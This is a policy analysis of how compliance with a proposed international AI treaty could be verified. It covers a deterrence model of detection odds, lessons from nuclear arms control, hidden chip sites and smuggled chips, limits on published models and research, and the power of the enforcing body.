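Checks can deter cheating without being perfect. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 4 to a country, cheating unseen is worth 5, and getting caught is worth 1 because the rival then starts racing too. If *q* is the chance of detection, the average value of cheating is:

5(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 5 − 4*q*

This is no better than 4 once *q* reaches 25%, so even a one-in-four chance of getting caught would be enough to sustain the deal.

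The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a secret superintelligence. If it were worth 20 instead of 5, the chance of detection would have to reach 84%. Fairly weak checks might deter a leader who expects AI to bring steady economic gains, but they would not deter one who expects it to decide the contest between the two countries.

Several weak checks can add up if they all cover the same kind of cheating. Three independent methods that each have a 10% chance of catching a particular violation together have a 27% chance of catching it. But power meters in declared data centres don't help find a secret one, and a sensible cheat will choose the route with the fewest checks.

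The model also treats getting caught as a single event with a known penalty, although detection helps little if it comes after the cheating government has built the system it wanted. It assumes, too, that punishment always follows detection. If the other government responded to only half of the violations it found, the required chance of detection would double to 50%.

Estimates of false alarms are also missing. If sensors wrongly flagged 1% of 500 compliant data centres each year, inspectors would have five cases to investigate, any of which might damage relations. Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous findings in stages, first with a request for clarification, then with a closer investigation or a temporary shutdown.

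Checks can also deter cheating without reassuring the other side. A country that faces a 25% chance of detection may decide not to cheat, but its rival knows that the checks would miss three out of four violations. The rival might leave the agreement out of fear, even if nobody had broken it.

### What nuclear inspectors could count

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. The START I treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on no more than 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and the two sides shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras.

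Nuclear warheads are easier to hide than missile silos, submarines and bombers, which are large, expensive and hard to disguise. Arms control negotiators therefore often limited the missiles and aircraft that carried warheads instead of the warheads themselves. AI negotiators would similarly count chips instead of dangerous models. But there are millions of these chips, and the same chip can be used to train a forbidden model and later to run a permitted one.

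Inspectors cannot count AI models, because a model can be copied in minutes and fits on a few storage drives. A deleted training run may also leave no trace, whereas inspectors can sometimes find particles of enriched uranium years after enrichment has stopped. The evidence would have to come from chip records and network logs, which would exist only if monitoring had started beforehand.

More efficient algorithms could let AI become more capable even under a cap on compute. Using launchers as a proxy for nuclear arsenals had a similar flaw. In 1972 the SALT I agreements froze the number of US and Soviet missile launchers. Both countries then fitted more missiles with several warheads, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed within the limit.

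Arms control could also tolerate small errors, because a few hidden warheads hardly changed the balance when each side had thousands. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so they can't accept a verification system that fails even occasionally. People who are less certain of this might accept checks that reliably catch the largest projects.

The 1963 nuclear test ban is a precedent for that approach. It left out underground explosions because they were difficult to detect, and later agreements dealt with them. Governments could likewise begin with only the largest training runs and cover smaller ones as their methods of checking improved. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which studied earlier security agreements, suggests that how much intrusion governments accepted would probably depend on how dangerous they thought AI was.

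### Secret sites and chips already sold

A government that wanted to cheat might hide chips rather than falsify records at an inspected site. Ten thousand H100s need about seven megawatts of electricity before cooling, and the power lines and heat would be hard to conceal. A thousand need only 0.7 megawatts and could be hidden in a factory that already uses a lot of power.

Such a site could break MIRI's limit within a month, but a thousand chips would need almost eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. A small secret site is therefore a serious threat to a strict limit but a much smaller threat to an agreement that covers only the biggest models. It would become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

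Chips already on the market, including those smuggled into China, are a bigger problem. Anyone who gathered 100,000 H100s in one place could reach 10^24 operations in seven hours. Investigators would find some of the chips already sold by checking sales records, interviewing technicians, and paying people to hand chips over. China would have to help, and the US might have to promise not to punish the buyers.

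Checking compliance would also get easier over time, because AI chips usually stay useful for only a few years. If inspectors tracked every new chip, untracked chips would make up a shrinking share of the total. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share. They are right in the short term, but old chips break down and need spare parts, so a large secret stock would become harder to keep running.

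### Published models and research that needs few chips

No agreement could recall published models, so MIRI's draft tries to limit how much people can improve them by banning further training above 10^23 operations. Sixteen chips would take about six months to perform that many. But removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power, so the draft would do little to stop criminals from misusing models already available. A freeze on training would still prevent more dangerous models from being published.

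Research is harder to control than training because a new algorithm may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that inspectors could miss a small group working on a different approach to AI. They would rely mainly on the law to deter most researchers, who want honest jobs and careers, and on whistleblowers to report the rest.

The research ban is probably the weakest part of the draft. The United States has restricted nuclear research since 1946, including ideas that private citizens develop on their own, but the courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. AI methods are already public, and far more people work with them. A ban would also stop some useful work, such as the design of more efficient chips. Without a ban, governments would have to keep lowering the limit on training, so they might do better to accept a shorter slowdown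 than to try to police research for decades.

### The power of the enforcing body

MIRI's draft treaty would create an organisation that could track the world's AI chips and decide who may train a model, and would give most of that power to the United States and China. The two governments could change the treaty for every other member, and their inspectors would receive everything the technical body learned. This is far from the independent oversight that Guterres asked for, and countries such as Brazil and France would have good reason to object.

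Scher and colleagues answer that having no agreement would be worse, because they expect that one to ten people would then end up in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That may be true if superintelligence is close, but a government that considers the danger remote would be giving up real freedom to avoid it.

To reduce the risk, Baker and colleagues would limit checks to very large projects, use technology that keeps models and data confidential, and require several parties to approve any action that shuts down chips. They warn against developing better lie detectors for interviews because governments could abuse them.

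Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters, though these are not part of their draft agreement. The switches would discourage either country from leaving the agreement, but hospitals, banks and armies may come to depend on the clusters. If they do, a stolen code or a false alarm could do as much damage as an attack. Chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running would be somewhat safer, because a mistaken refusal could be reversed.
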